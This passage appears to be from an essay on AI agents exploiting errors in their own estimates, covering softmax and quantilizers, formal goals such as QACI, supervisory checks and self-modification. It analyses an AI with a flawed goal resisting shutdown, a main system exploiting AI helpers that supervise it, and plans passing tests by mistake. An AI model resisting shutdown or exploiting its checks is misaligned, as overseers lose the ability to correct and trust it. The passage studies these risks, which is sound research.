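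Turner also describes how one part of a mind can mislead another. Someone who wants a golden laptop may tell themselves that buying it would stimulate the economy and so help people. Turner expects this kind of motivated reasoning to disappear once an agent is intelligent enough to reconcile its values.

Dai worries more that an AI as competent as a whole society might have to search as much as the society does, and would then encounter dangerous ideas as often. Suppose one idea in a million is convincing but disastrous. A person who considers three plans a day for fifty years has about a 5% chance of encountering one. An AI that considers a billion ideas will encounter about a thousand, and must reject all of them.

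Dai also expected an AI that maximizes to beat an otherwise equal AI that doesn't. Turner thought the reverse, because a maximizer has to spend effort protecting its evaluations from its own search. The experiments support each view in different settings. Looking further ahead made chess and Go programs much stronger, while sampling more answers for a reward model to score made language models worse at mathematics. More search gives an AI a competitive advantage if its estimates remain accurate under that search, or if their failures appear only after the competition is over.

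Dai would rather make evaluation safer than give up searching. Charitable funders, for instance, receive many proposals, some written to exploit the funders' judgement, and respond by checking proposals more carefully. Turner agreed that funders should do this, but said that nobody designing a charitable system from scratch would fill it with applicants whose only aim was a good evaluation.

### Choosing less sharply

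Another commenter on Turner and Baker's essay suggested replacing maximization with *softmax*, which picks each option with a probability proportional to

e^(Û(x)/T).

The *temperature*, T, controls how strongly the agent favours high estimates. When T is close to zero, the agent nearly always takes the option with the highest estimate, and when T is very high, it chooses almost at random. *we can do better than argmax* recommends softmax for setting charitable priorities. It warns that people who always back the top option can get stuck on one that is only locally best, or switch repeatedly at great expense when two options are almost equal.

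Softmax gives some protection against overestimates. With T = 1, an agent using it would choose the flat that looks like an 8 over the one that looks like a 7 about 73% of the time, instead of always. For the million designs, the results depend heavily on the temperature.

| Temperature | Chance of choosing the bad design | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004% | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 0.07% | 0.20 |
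| 0.1 | 18% | 1.7 |
| 0.05 | almost 100% | 9 |

The best quantilizer lost only 0.004 on the same problem. If all options start out equally likely, softmax is the same as choosing with a KL penalty, with T in place of β, so it has the same weakness when errors are heavy-tailed.

The commenter also made the stronger claim that predictions about the distant future are so uncertain that small faults in a goal matter less as plans get longer, and that all long plans converge on keeping options open and gaining influence. Dai gave the counterexample of people trying to shut down an AI with a flawed goal. The AI would expect far more value from resisting than from complying, so softmax would make it resist almost every time. If the two estimates differ by ten times the temperature, the odds of resisting are about 22,000 to 1. And even if an AI would gain influence whatever its goal, it can still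 use that influence for the flawed goal later.

### Whether a capable AI would work out a formal goal

Defenders of formal goals such as QACI hold that an AI can pursue its goal without computing it. The designers only have to refer to the right thing, as someone can refer to the contents of a closed box without knowing what is inside. A capable AI will learn what people value anyway, as part of understanding the world. It could then recognize that the formal goal largely amounts to those values, without running the calculation that defines it.

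A critic asked what would stop an AI from making a catastrophic mistake before it understands its goal, if it must also be confident enough to do anything useful in the meantime. The critic cited Mao Zedong and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who may have had the wrong values or may have had good ones and miscalculated.

The defender blamed human overconfidence, which may have evolved because people who believe their own lies deceive others more easily. The defender thought an AI trained without that pressure should have a better sense of what it doesn't know, but was only 60% confident of this and considered that too low to risk the universe on. The critic doubted that training would be so different, since an AI that learns social skills has to deal with other agents, and developers already penalize AIs for saying things they dislike. The defender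 also suggested adding a rule against doing harm, but nobody in the discussion worked one out.

The defender's argument describes an AI that has already learned a great deal, so it doesn't answer the critic's question about earlier decisions. Suppose a plan has a 99% chance of being worth 10 and a 1% chance of being worth −10,000. Its expected value is about −90, so an AI that knows these odds will wait. If the AI instead estimates the chance of disaster at 0.01%, it calculates an expected value of about 9. It may go ahead, even though it has the right goal and is trying to be careful.

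Turner counts most versions of indirect normativity as grader-optimization, because the AI aims for a high rating from an idealized judge. This objection concerns faults in the definition of the goal. If the hypothetical person in QACI can be fooled, then fooling them really does produce a high U, so even an AI that estimated U perfectly would exploit that fault. Estimation errors are a separate problem, because an AI that estimated U badly could cause a disaster even if the definition had no fault.

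### Checking the checks

In the last example, the AI's caution depended on its estimate of how likely it was to be wrong. It could check that estimate too, but the check would produce another estimate, and so on without end.

This regress does little harm if each check catches errors that the others miss. Suppose an agent searches a million options and badly overestimates 1% of them, or 10,000. If each check independently catches 90% of the remaining errors, four checks leave about one error, and six leave a 1% chance that any remain. A search ten times as long needs only one more check. But if no check can recognize 1% of the errors, about 100 will remain however many checks the agent adds.

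Checks are harder to keep independent when the search depends on them. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) considers AI systems that help supervise another AI. The main system is more likely to exploit such a helper if it is trained on the helper's output or understands its own situation, and less likely if its goal is largely unrelated to that output. An agent pursuing a goal does not aim to fool its own checks, but if it keeps proposing plans until one passes, it will still tend to select plans that pass by mistake, as happened with the programs that passed their tests.

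The regress is also less dangerous when waiting loses little value. Suppose that by waiting, the AI can find out whether its plan would be disastrous, and that waiting loses 0.1 units of value while a disaster would lose 10,000. Waiting is then better whenever the chance of disaster is above about 1 in 100,000. The real chance is 1%, so the AI could underestimate it several hundredfold and still make the right decision. If waiting lost 50 units, underestimating the chance by more than half would lead the AI to act without waiting.

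An agent that can undo its actions may not need an accurate estimate of its own errors. In a trust-region method, for instance, a bad prediction wastes only a test, and because the test gives the true value, the method doesn't have to keep estimating the errors in its error estimates. An agent whose goal is uncomputable can't get the true value from a test. For irreversible actions, it has to rely on proofs, limits to its search, or checks that may miss the same errors it does.

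### When the agent changes itself

An agent that tries to correct its own faults may accidentally take an irreversible step. A reader gave Turner the example of the child who wants to work hard. The child reads about neurosurgery, concludes that an operation would help him concentrate, asks a friend to perform it, and dies as a result. Turner agreed that the child could make such a mistake, but stressed that the child would not be looking for plans that fool him.

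Tom Everitt and colleagues showed in 2016 that a perfectly rational agent has no reason to make harmful changes to itself if it foresees their effects and judges them by its present goal. In a passage that Turner quotes, Abram Demski illustrates the principle with a box that gives rewards. An agent that judges possible futures by the box as it is now sees no benefit in modifying it. Turner adds that this doesn't solve the problem of exploited estimates, because the child who wants good evaluations also uses his present model of his mother and searches for errors in it.

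Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak showed in 2020 that the reassuring result fails for agents with bounded rationality. If an agent sometimes chooses actions slightly worse than the best available, the ability to modify itself can make its losses grow exponentially over time. In their analysis, the losses from other faults, such as a somewhat wrong goal or an inaccurate model of the world, did not grow this way. An agent that relies on rough estimates will often choose slightly worse actions, so the finding applies to it.

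The growth comes from discounting. Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1 and counts for 10% less with every step of delay, and the agent accepts any action whose total discounted reward is within 0.06 of the best. A modification that makes the agent useless from step 50 onwards lowers that total, as calculated now, by only about 0.05, so the agent may accept it.

| Step from which the agent looks ahead | Loss from the modification |
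|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 0.7 |
| 40 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 10 |

By step 50 the agent has lost everything it could still have gained. Without the modification, it would have made a new decision at every step, and from any point onward it could have lost at most 0.6 in total through its small mistakes.

The agent could protect itself by making only temporary changes. If every modification expires after ten steps, one that causes a loss of at most 0.06 at the start can never cause a loss of more than about 0.17 at any later step. But this works only if the modified agent can't cancel the expiry and does nothing in those ten steps that the restored agent couldn't undo.
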